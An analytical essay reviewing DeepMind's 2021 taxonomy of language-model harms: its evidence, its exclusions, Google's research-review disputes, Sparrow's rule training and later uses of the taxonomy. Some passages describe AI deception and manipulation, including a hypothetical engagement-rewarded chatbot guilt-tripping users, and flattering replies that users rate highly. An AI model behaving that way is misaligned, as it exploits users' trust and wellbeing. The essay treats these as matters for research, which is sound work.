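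The taxonomy calls this a study of "human-like chatbots", which makes it sound closer to language models than it was. The wider evidence was also less settled than the taxonomy suggests. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) wrote that findings were mixed on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism explains people's social responses to technology.

The main evidence on the disclosure of private information is a 2019 study by Carolin Ischen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. The study had about 230 participants and compared a human-like chatbot, a machine-like chatbot and a website. Participants saw the human-like chatbot as more human than the machine-like one. This was associated with fewer privacy concerns, which were in turn associated with revealing more. Participants were also more likely to follow the human-like chatbot's recommendation.

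Weidinger and colleagues report the difference between the two chatbots but leave out the website. Participants found the website just as human-like as the human-like chatbot, and the result on disclosure did not hold between those two. So the study supports the claim that a chatbot's style matters, but not the claim that people reveal more to a human-like chatbot than to a good website.

Ischen's team also ran an experiment on persuasion, which AIhub's *I am here to assist you today* (2021) describes. They randomly assigned a representative sample of the Dutch population to get health insurance recommendations from either a chatbot or an interactive website. The chatbot was more persuasive because people enjoyed using it more, and how human it seemed was not particularly relevant. This fits poorly with the taxonomy's explanation that users are vulnerable because chatbots seem human, since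 a company could make a chatbot persuasive simply by making it pleasant.

Later experiments give the taxonomy more support. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* reports that people were more inclined to disclose information to a chatbot with a human-like conversational style, particularly when it also looked human-like. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which participants revealed more, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. This result favours the first explanation for confiding over Darcy's. But the participants had been misled, while most people who open a chatbot app know it isn't a person.

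The labels in this risk area are hard to reconcile. The taxonomy calls stereotyped personas "observed" because of evidence from voice assistants, but calls the other two risks "anticipated" even though it cites experiments on them with similar systems. This may be because anyone can hear a stereotype by switching on the assistant, while evidence of misplaced trust has to come from watching users, which researchers had already done in some cases.

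### Two other lab papers from 2021

One such case appears in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, July 2021), by researchers from Facebook and several universities. In a 2018 study by Timothy Bickmore and colleagues, a participant told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that they could drink until then, which could have been fatal. The taxonomy's bibliography includes Bickmore's study, but the entry on overreliance doesn't mention it. The case shows someone trusting an assistant too much, although nothing in the exchange suggests they did so because Siri seemed human.

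Dinan and colleagues named three harmful effects. In the "impostor effect", a system gives unsafe advice when the stakes are high. In the "instigator effect", it produces offensive content itself, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. In the "yea-sayer effect", it agrees with something harmful the user has said. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless alone but not after a hateful remark, so a filter that checks each reply separately will miss it. Weidinger and colleagues borrowed the last two terms for their entry on stereotyped personas. The terms fit poorly there because both describe what a system says in a conversation, while a persona can carry a stereotype whatever the conversation is about.

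The Facebook paper came closest to the taxonomy in its discussion of an imaginary companion chatbot. The chatbot could comfort lonely people, but they might come to depend on it, lose interest in other people and become less tolerant of human impatience. Training a good artificial friend might also require the company to collect intimate conversations. Dinan and colleagues also imagined a system that always tells people what they most want to hear, and asked whether governments should regulate it "like a drug" or let users decide. The taxonomy mentions companionship agents and addictive applications, but is less specific than the Facebook paper about emotional dependence.

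Four months earlier, DeepMind had published its own paper on the behaviour of such systems, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). Four of its six authors, including Weidinger, also worked on the taxonomy. *Alignment of Language Agents* is about harm that arises by accident, when designers train a system towards a goal that differs from what they want. It carefully defines deception and manipulation, and neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

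The definition of deception comes from research on animal signals. A system deceives someone if three conditions hold:

- The person registers a signal from it, or the absence of one.
- They respond in a way that would be appropriate if something were true, and that benefits the system.
- That thing is false.

"Benefit" here means a better score on the system's training objective. Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation also requires this benefit, but not a false signal. Instead, the person must respond as they do because the system has bypassed their rational deliberation, put them in a faulty state of mind or pressured them.

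Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations. When a user says goodnight, the chatbot answers that it will be lonely, and the user feels guilty and stays for another hour. This meets the definition of manipulation because the user stays under emotional pressure and the extra hour raises the chatbot's reward. Now suppose a model trained only to predict text produces the same sentence. That model gets no reward if the user stays, so the sentence counts as an error under the definition.

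The distinction helps engineers, because they can remove the incentive by changing the reward. It is less useful for a list of harms, because the harm to the user is the same either way. The taxonomy's entry on manipulation is broader and includes unintended nudging. It cites Kenton and colleagues as one of two sources on why such nudging can be a safety problem.

These two papers described much of the first two risks before DeepMind released its taxonomy. Kenton and colleagues mention "undue trust" in a system that people could easily mistake for a human, and explain manipulation in more depth than the taxonomy does. Dinan and colleagues cover dangerous advice, unhealthy reliance and the conflict between companionship and privacy. Neither paper makes the assistant's own gender or ethnicity a main topic.

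However, both papers put trust on their lists of issues outside their scope. Kenton and colleagues listed it as a single item, and Dinan and colleagues gave "trust and relationships" a short paragraph next to environmental costs. The taxonomy made it one of six headings. That was useful, judging by what Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues later found in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024). They collected 1,580 ethics statements from language-technology papers of 2022 and 2023, in which the most frequent concerns included bias, misuse and privacy. They also surveyed 200 people, and those who didn't work in the field raised worries that were missing from the researchers' statements, including isolation and over-dependence. They recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so the survey can't show how common these worries are among the public. But it suggests that researchers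 tended to overlook a problem that other people noticed.

### An experiment DeepMind could have run

Weidinger and colleagues wrote that there was little research on how people interact with powerful conversational agents, "partly due to limited accessibility of such agents" to the researchers who study these interactions. DeepMind had a powerful model and could have given those researchers access to it.

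One experiment would have needed only Gopher, two written instructions and some paid volunteers. The first would give Gopher a name, a friendly manner and a habit of talking about its feelings. The second would have it answer plainly and describe itself as a program. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to one version and have them ask it a set of factual questions, including one that Gopher was known to get wrong. They would record whether the volunteer accepted the wrong answer, and give them the right one afterwards. They could also add a few casual questions about the volunteer's life to measure how much people reveal to each version.

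The required number of volunteers depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 40% of people accept the wrong answer from the plain version and 50% accept it from the friendly one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384 people

The 7.84 is a standard multiplier for those two percentages. The experiment would take fewer than 800 volunteers for perhaps half an hour each, which is cheap compared with training Gopher. DeepMind could have extended it to the smaller models in the Gopher family, to see whether people's trust grows faster than accuracy as models get larger.

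The dialogue section of the Gopher paper includes conversations in which Gopher makes confident mistakes, but Rae and colleagues don't test whether a user would have believed them. They asked people to compare replies from the instructed Gopher with replies from a version trained further on dialogue. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred each about equally often. These ratings don't show whether the replies misled anyone, because people can like a misleading reply.

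Limited access only partly explains the lack of research, because outsiders could have run most of this experiment too. Some university researchers could query GPT-3, which OpenAI offered in several sizes, and Facebook had released its chatbot BlenderBot for anyone to download. Researchers could also have used an old method that requires no model, the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person types the replies while the volunteer believes a program is writing them. The hidden person can follow a script that includes mistakes, so researchers could have studied trust in a perfectly fluent chatbot years before one existed. The results would show how people respond to such mistakes, though not how often a real model makes them.

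### Studies that needed a company's users

A short experiment can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot every day for months, or how many of them are harmed. By 2025 OpenAI had the data to study this, because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT every week.

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Jason Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in over 3 million conversations without anyone having to read them. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Only OpenAI could have supplied the conversations, and a study of a few hundred volunteers could easily have missed such a small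 group.

The other paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

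The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with others. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent, which fits the taxonomy's account of overreliance.

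The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. The findings about heavy use are therefore weaker than randomised evidence, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all made people lonelier. A university could have run this experiment with ordinary accounts and enough money, though OpenAI's cooperation made it easier.

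OpenAI published figures on users in distress in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so the first figure means

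800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The figure for psychosis or mania is about 560,000. Outsiders could not have produced these estimates and cannot check them without access to the conversations.

Such rare events are also difficult to count. If 150 of 100,000 users are in a suicidal crisis, a classifier that finds all 150 but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will flag about 100 more people, raising the estimate from 0.15% to 0.25%. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers considerably. Clinicians who reviewed the model's replies for the company agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

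The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress either. Many people in a crisis may have turned to it because they were already unwell, and some of them may have received good advice. To find out whether it did cause distress, researchers would have to follow similar people who did and did not use the chatbot and compare them.

Anthropic released a related study in January 2026, *Who's in Charge?* by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. This resembles a harm the taxonomy warned of, in which people hand over control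 to a system they trust blindly.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A company that trains its chatbot on such ratings may reward the flattering system that Dinan and colleagues imagined in 2021. Only a company with a popular product could have found this pattern in everyday use.

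## What the lab setting may have left out

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their findings about users who were in distress or relied too heavily on a chatbot. A company can also withhold such findings or discourage its staff from raising a subject. DeepMind was training large models when its staff wrote the taxonomy, so the company's interests may have affected which risks they listed.

### What the taxonomy excludes

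Weidinger and colleagues covered harms from operating a language model and set aside harms from building one. They named three that they set aside: the environmental impact of training, the ethics of the hardware supply chain, and the working conditions of "ghost workers", who label data out of public view. Such a worker might spend all day reading abusive comments to help train a filter that recognises them.

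Because of this boundary, the taxonomy covers people who check a chatbot's replies after its launch but, oddly, not those who did nearly the same job before it. In their entry on jobs, Weidinger and colleagues warn that customer service staff may end up monitoring a model's output, and that this work could be monotonous and faster-paced, with less autonomy. They base this on what happened to some factory and warehouse workers after robots arrived.

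They also left out:

- risks that depend on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people
- risks that depend on a specific application
- the benefits of language models, and so any judgement about whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

They did not apply the second of these strictly, since conversational agents are an application and have their own risk area. Leaving out benefits doesn't obviously favour a developer, because a list of harms alone makes the technology look worse. But it also meant they never had to decide whether a model like Gopher was worth building. They wrote that they saw "tremendous potential" in language models, but they left the benefits to separate research.

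### Whether to build larger models at all

After describing the 21 risks, Weidinger and colleagues write that they believe "in each case, there are feasible paths to mitigation", although some of these need further research. Unlike a choice of scope, this is a claim about the world that needs evidence, and they give little. In the entry on creative work, they describe a harm that copyright law may not prevent and suggest no remedy. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that for some very high-stakes uses, nobody may be able to give strong enough assurances about a language model's performance.

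The authors recommended against some uses. They wrote that a model is not safe to deploy if its developers haven't dealt sufficiently with harmful language, and that some surveillance tools may be objectionable even if they work accurately. But their seven kinds of remedy don't include training a smaller model or not training one at all. The closest is "research management", which means steering research towards particular aspects of language models.

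In the Parrots paper, Bender and colleagues asked whether the field or the public needed larger models. They advocated backing off from ever larger models and putting more effort into understanding how existing ones produce their results. In their essay on the paper, Sánchez García and Gasser also asked whether such models were worth pursuing. As an alternative, they suggested work on languages with little digital text, since it requires smaller systems and can involve the languages' speakers.

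Working for a company that had just trained Gopher may have discouraged DeepMind's authors from asking when developers should refuse to build a model. They may also have sincerely believed that the risks were manageable, since people who think nobody should build such models are less likely to join a company that builds them. In that case, the lab would have influenced the taxonomy through its hiring, without anyone having to cut anything from the paper. Bommasani and colleagues did ask the question in 2021, so it was not too radical for a broad survey of risks at the time.

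### Google's dispute with its own researchers

Google, DeepMind's sister company, tried to keep its employees' names off the Parrots paper. In November 2020 a senior manager told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several of her team members. She left Google in early December. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains her email to colleagues and the reply to staff from Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research.

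By Gebru's account, she told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it. She sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback and waited two months for comments from both teams. Then a meeting appeared on her calendar with about two and a half hours' notice. At the meeting, her manager's manager told her that she had to retract the paper by 27 November. Google would not tell her who had criticised it, and offered only to have her manager read her a confidential document. She wrote a detailed response, which she said the company ignored.

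Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it was submitted to the conference before the reviewers responded. In his view, the paper ignored too much relevant research, including later work on the environmental side showing that large models could be much more efficient, and recent work on reducing bias.

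The two accounts of the timing are compatible, because telling the public relations team about a planned paper is different from submitting a finished draft for review. Authors can usually meet objections like Dean's by adding a few paragraphs and references, so his objections don't explain why Google demanded a withdrawal. The published version discusses smaller models and tools for measuring energy use, though it contains little on technical methods for reducing bias. But Bender and colleagues were still consulting web sources in January 2021, so the draft Google reviewed may have been different.

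According to Sánchez García and Gasser, the conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru lost her job, so its referees considered it good enough to publish. Google was also willing to let the paper appear without its employees' names, which suggests the company was concerned about being associated with it. A defender of Google could reply that an employer's standards apply only to work its staff publish as employees.

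Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted in the review, and that Google accepted her resignation when it would not meet them. Gebru says Google fired her. She had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday, and MIT Technology Review reported that she lost access to her work email before she returned. By her own account, reported by Data Center Dynamics, she had offered to resign later if Google refused to discuss the paper further. Whether this is called a resignation or a firing, Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed.

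Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, in February 2021 after a five-week investigation. The company accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatised the team and that Google was punishing its members for that trauma, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* (2021) reported that the day before Mitchell's firing, the company had told employees it would adjust its policies on research and diversity. Because Google's stated reason was the alleged removal of documents and data, her dismissal is weaker evidence of interference with research than the order to withdraw the paper.

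### Google's review of sensitive research

The Parrots paper was not the only one in which Google's managers had intervened. In December 2020 two Reuters journalists, Dave and Dastin, reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which three employees said began that June. It required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects, such as the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Bias in Google's own services was also on the list. The journalists described changes to three papers:

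- A draft on recommendation systems, which YouTube uses, raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The published version instead said that such systems can promote accurate information, and the authors removed all references to Google products.
- The authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source.
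- Researchers found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. A draft explained that this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The authors removed those legal risks after the company's reviews.

The last of these is almost certainly the study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that both the Parrots paper and the taxonomy cite. If so, Google's reviewers had already influenced the legal interpretation, though not the finding, in some of the evidence available to DeepMind's authors.

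Mitchell and three other Google researchers told Dave and Dastin they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Google declined to comment on the story, but Dean had said it supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review process. The journalists could not determine whether the Parrots paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

Their report doesn't mention DeepMind, which was then a separate company within Alphabet, so it doesn't settle whether the review applied to DeepMind's papers. The taxonomy's acknowledgements list seven people who commented on drafts, including Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. So at least one senior figure read it before publication, but this doesn't show that anyone asked for cuts.

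The taxonomy includes two of the subjects that Google's reviewers had toned down. Weidinger and colleagues write that researchers have linked recommendation systems to polarisation and lower well-being, and they warn that chatbots could have similar effects. They also mention that models may reproduce copyrighted text and that lawyers dispute whether this is a violation. If DeepMind had a similar review, it allowed both passages, though both are cautious. The first names no video platform, and the second is a single sentence.

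### Do the exclusions show pressure?

Data labelling, hardware and the energy used in training all place burdens on other people, so a model's developer might prefer not to discuss them. DeepMind's researchers might have chosen a safer scope without a manager forbidding these subjects, which would leave no record. Work on the taxonomy had only just begun when Google and Gebru parted, and the researchers could see what had happened at their sister company. However, Mind Matters' *Google’s Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) mentions DeepMind researchers among more than 4,500 people who signed an open letter demanding transparency from Google, so at least some of them were willing to criticise it in public.

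The exclusions were probably not meant to hide anything. Weidinger and colleagues list them near the beginning and give references on ghost workers and hardware. Much of the sixth risk area covers environmental and labour harms, though it leaves out the training stage.

The taxonomy excluded the energy used to train models. Gopher had no outside users, so most of its emissions must have come from training. The taxonomy therefore left out most of the environmental harm that DeepMind had caused with its own model. But Rae and colleagues published an estimate of those emissions in the Gopher paper on the same day, so DeepMind was evidently not trying to conceal the figure.

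The comparison with the Parrots paper also weakens the suspicion. Bender and colleagues made training energy one of their main topics but did not discuss data workers or hardware supply chains. They were hardly trying to protect the industry, so authors can evidently omit these subjects for other reasons. The comparison would be stronger if most of Bender's group had not worked at Google.

Abeba Birhane's name on the taxonomy is further evidence that not everyone who wrote it was sympathetic to large models. She was a prominent critic of large, carelessly collected datasets, and the Parrots paper twice quotes a paper she wrote with Vinay Prabhu on the faults of image collections. However, she was one of 23 authors, and she may have agreed to the taxonomy's contents without having chosen its scope.

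The suspicion that the lab setting shaped what the taxonomy left out is weakest for distant risks. Several of the taxonomy's authors had already written about deception and manipulation by badly trained systems in *Alignment of Language Agents*, so DeepMind had evidently let its staff publish on AI safety.

An exclusion that independent authors would often make anyway is weak evidence of pressure. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that DeepMind's interests shaped the taxonomy's scope. Suppose also that authors under such influence would leave out training nine times in ten, and authors free of it six times in ten. Once you learn that they left it out, the chance becomes

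(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

These numbers are invented, but the chance would rise much further only if independent authors rarely made the same choice. Dave and Dastin had much better evidence about the paper on recommendation systems because they could compare a draft with the published version.

### What companies and universities study

A large sample of papers might show whether companies tend to avoid certain subjects, which a single document can't. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

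They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas in which they thought deployed systems posed serious risks. If only half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. The eight areas together accounted for about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Dividing the counts for each area by these totals shows where the two groups differ:

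| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| False statements and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |

Universities published nearly three times as much as companies on misinformation, relative to their output, while companies published twice as much on errors. This fits the idea that commercial interests influence research, because customers notice errors and reducing them improves a company's product. The differences on persuasion, audits and copyright are too small to mean much, since each company figure represents seven papers or fewer.

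Strauss and colleagues also claim that only academics now give attention to ethics and bias. But their charts omit any category in which an institution had few papers or citations, so they show only that academics publish much more on it. Companies do not neglect safety in general, since about 16% of their papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities. However, they concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release.

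The study does not show why the two groups differ. Strauss and colleagues plausibly argue that companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publicise harms from their products. But researchers may also choose employers that share their interests, and universities have medical schools. The sample ended just as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their studies of emotional dependence on ChatGPT, so the companies' record on that subject may have improved since.

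The study is limited as evidence about the taxonomy. None of its search terms concerns energy, data workers or hardware, so it can't show whether companies avoid the subjects that DeepMind's authors excluded. It also combines Google, which is known to have had a sensitive topics review, with DeepMind, which may not have had it, so any difference between them is hidden. Together they account for 63% of the company papers. Strauss and colleagues do name DeepMind's work on the social effects of AI as an exception to the general pattern, and cite research led by Laura Weidinger.

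The number of papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues cite a news report that the company may have been withholding research for competitive reasons, and suggest that its shift from pure research towards products also contributed. The taxonomy left out Gopher's emissions, but readers in 2021 could find them in another DeepMind paper. If the company now publishes less, readers have fewer ways to fill such gaps.

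## Who used the taxonomy, inside DeepMind and outside it

DeepMind controlled the training and release of its own models, so it could act on the taxonomy itself. Gopher is the obvious model to check for signs that it did.

In their discussion of safety, Rae and colleagues cite the taxonomy as an overview of harms and name it among the safety research that DeepMind had begun. They don't give it there as a reason for keeping Gopher private, though someone may have raised it when the company made that decision, since many of the same people worked on both papers.

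Rae and colleagues argued that developers can deal with many harms better after a model's main training than during it. Training a model like Gopher is so expensive that a mistake in it may last a long time. What counts as harmful also depends on the product. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation program has to keep it if the original was abusive. They acknowledged that if the later fixes failed, the faults would remain until someone trained a new model.

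### Where Sparrow's rules came from

In September 2022 DeepMind tried this approach on Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions and can search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes the 23 rules DeepMind used to train it. Ten of the paper's 34 authors had also worked on the taxonomy.

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, plus a written example of good conversation. This early version rarely produced harmful language unless a user provoked it, so the researchers had few failures to learn from. They searched the literature for possible failures, wrote rules against them, and then looked for cases where the model broke the rules. The risks they chose broadly fell under three of the taxonomy's six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; misinformation; and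 human-computer interaction. Two rules clearly reflect the last area, one against claiming feelings or religious beliefs and another against pretending to be human.

The taxonomy helped the researchers decide which harms to consider, but they relied on other sources for much of the wording of their rules. They considered terms such as "toxicity" too vague for a rule, so they took narrower definitions from a classification of online abuse and a study of microaggressions. A legal expert at the company advised on the rules about legal, financial and medical advice. They set aside environmental harm and wider questions of social justice because a rule about what a chatbot may say can't address them.

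Sparrow would probably have had similar rules without the taxonomy. Glaese and colleagues note that Sparrow's rules resemble the safety objectives for LaMDA, a Google chatbot. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, so its researchers may well have settled most of those objectives before DeepMind released the taxonomy.

### How DeepMind trained and tested Sparrow

The researchers collected two kinds of judgement from paid raters. In one task, a rater saw an unfinished conversation with several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, a rater received a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had. The researchers used these judgements to train two further models, one to predict which replies people would prefer and the other to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule.

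DeepMind then trained Sparrow on questions from a public dataset, conversations with people, and hostile questions generated by Chinchilla. Sparrow also continued its own earlier conversations, generating both the user's and the chatbot's turns. The reward for each reply combined the predicted preference with the average score across the rules.

When a user asks a question, the best version of Sparrow drafts eight answers, four of them based on search results, and gives the user the one with the highest score:

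score = P × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P measures how much people are likely to prefer the answer and is 0.5 for an average one. Each r is the predicted probability that the answer follows one of the n rules.

This formula makes any single rule fairly weak. Suppose an answer is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 10% chance of following the last. The part of the score that depends on the rules is then

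0.1^(1/23) ≈ 0.90

so a probable violation costs the answer only a tenth of its score. If people like it slightly more than average, with P at 0.56, it scores about 0.507 and beats an average answer that breaks no rules, which scores 0.5.

Training Sparrow on the rules worked overall. Raters who were trying to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. A model trained only to give replies that people preferred broke the rules more often, and the model broke them least when the researchers added both the rule scores and the hostile conversations. The 8% covers only 18 of the rules, and it is not an estimate for ordinary users, who mostly don't try to provoke a chatbot.

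The training did not help with five rules, those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggested that Sparrow sometimes found web pages that seemed to support a stereotype or a piece of medical advice. They had also collected less data on these rules, to protect the raters from distressing material. Three of the five belong to the taxonomy's first risk area, whose harms were hard to prevent even though other researchers had documented them better than almost any others.

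Sparrow's rules also apply to one conversation at a time. They can catch an insult, but not a tendency to describe doctors as men, because no single sentence about a male doctor breaks a rule. Glaese and colleagues found that their methods could make this kind of bias worse.

### Turning the list into tests

The taxonomy lists stereotypes as a risk but gives developers no method for measuring them. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem a few months before Sparrow. Ten of its 12 authors had worked on the taxonomy, which it cites beside the Parrots paper as a survey of the risks. It describes six things that a test designer should decide, including who would suffer the harm, which groups to compare and how much of the surrounding text to consider.

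The last of these matters because a sentence's meaning can change out of context. In their example, someone writes, "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." A program given only the second sentence would probably classify it as toxic.

Rauh and colleagues applied these distinctions to 17 existing tests:

- Only four measured harm that a single text can do alone.
- In all but three, the people harmed could include those whom the text described, so few tests were only about the reader or the apparent author.
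- None measured whether people lost real opportunities, such as loans or jobs.
- All were in English.

They also examined Perspective API, the program DeepMind had used to measure Gopher's toxicity. It predicts how readers of online comments will react, so researchers who use it to assess harm to the people a text describes are measuring something else. Long passages from a model may also differ too much from online comments for the scores to be informative.

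Gopher contributed more visibly to this paper than to the taxonomy. Rauh and colleagues say they drew on their experience of analysing Gopher, when they had found tests with unclear aims and poorly defined groups. But finding such faults did not require Gopher. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published a list of similar faults in tests of stereotyping, and Rauh and colleagues relied on that too.

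In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (October 2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind surveyed the available tests. They wanted developers to test for harm at three levels. For misinformation, a developer would first measure how often a model makes false statements, then whether people believe them, and finally whether the statements damage public trust in shared sources of information. A model that often makes false statements may do little harm if its users know to check them.

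The 2023 team needed a list of harms to sort the tests by, so they combined the taxonomy with the Stanford report, the paper by Dinan and colleagues, and several newer lists, some of which covered images and sound. They said the result was a basis for their survey, not new research. Within two years, DeepMind's own researchers were using the taxonomy as one source among many.

Weidinger and colleagues found 83 tests for stereotypes, toxicity and similar harms, of which 60 covered only text and about 14 concerned gender and occupation. Across all harms, three quarters of the tests covered text, four covered audio and none covered video. They found few tests for harms to human autonomy, the heading that had replaced human-computer interaction, although the taxonomy had drawn attention to that area almost two years earlier.

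The 2023 list's examples of socioeconomic harm also include companies not paying data annotators fairly, a harm that the taxonomy had excluded. This doesn't explain why the taxonomy left these workers out, but it shows that the company's researchers could later publish on the subject.

### The 2022 version

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a revised version of the taxonomy, appeared in June 2022 at the conference that had published the Parrots paper the year before. Reviewers from outside DeepMind had therefore judged it good enough to publish. It still has 21 risks in six areas, but two of the areas have new names.

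Later lists kept most of this structure. The last column below is from the AI Risk Repository, a database led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

| Taxonomy, 2021 | Revised version, 2022 | Google DeepMind's evaluation paper, 2023 | AI Risk Repository, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity |
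| Information hazards | Information hazards | Information and safety | Privacy and security |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| Malicious uses | Malicious uses | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | Human-computer interaction |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
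| (none) | (none) | (none) | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

### Citations by other developers and a government agency

Other companies mostly cited the taxonomy as background. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, says that language models can make up facts and write biased or toxic text. It cites several sources for this, including the taxonomy, the Parrots paper, the Stanford report, and the papers by Tamkin and Kenton. The claim would have been just as well supported without the taxonomy. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 similarly cites the taxonomy and the Parrots paper for risks such as bias, toxicity, leaks of private data, and malicious use.

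OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks, cites the taxonomy among its references on how language models may affect society. But the card has its own list of 12 topics. Several, such as privacy, disinformation and overreliance, match risks in the taxonomy. Others don't, including the risks that a model might seek power and that its release could speed up a race between developers. OpenAI had its own model to examine and had already worked on these subjects, so the overlap doesn't show that it took its list from DeepMind.

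In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI. The guide's bibliography lists the 2021 taxonomy, the 2022 version and the 2023 evaluation paper. It uses its own 12 risk categories rather than DeepMind's six areas. The bibliography shows that the agency knew of DeepMind's work, but not what the agency took from it.

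### Why the AI Risk Repository started from it

The AI Risk Repository is a stronger example of use because its creators built on the taxonomy's structure and explained why. They wanted to combine the many existing lists of AI risks in one database. The first edition appeared in 2024. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

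Their literature search in April 2024 produced 17,288 records. Reviewers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their decisions to put the most promising records first. They read 91 documents in full, and 43 met their criteria. By the end of 2025 they had added 31 more that experts and other readers had recommended.

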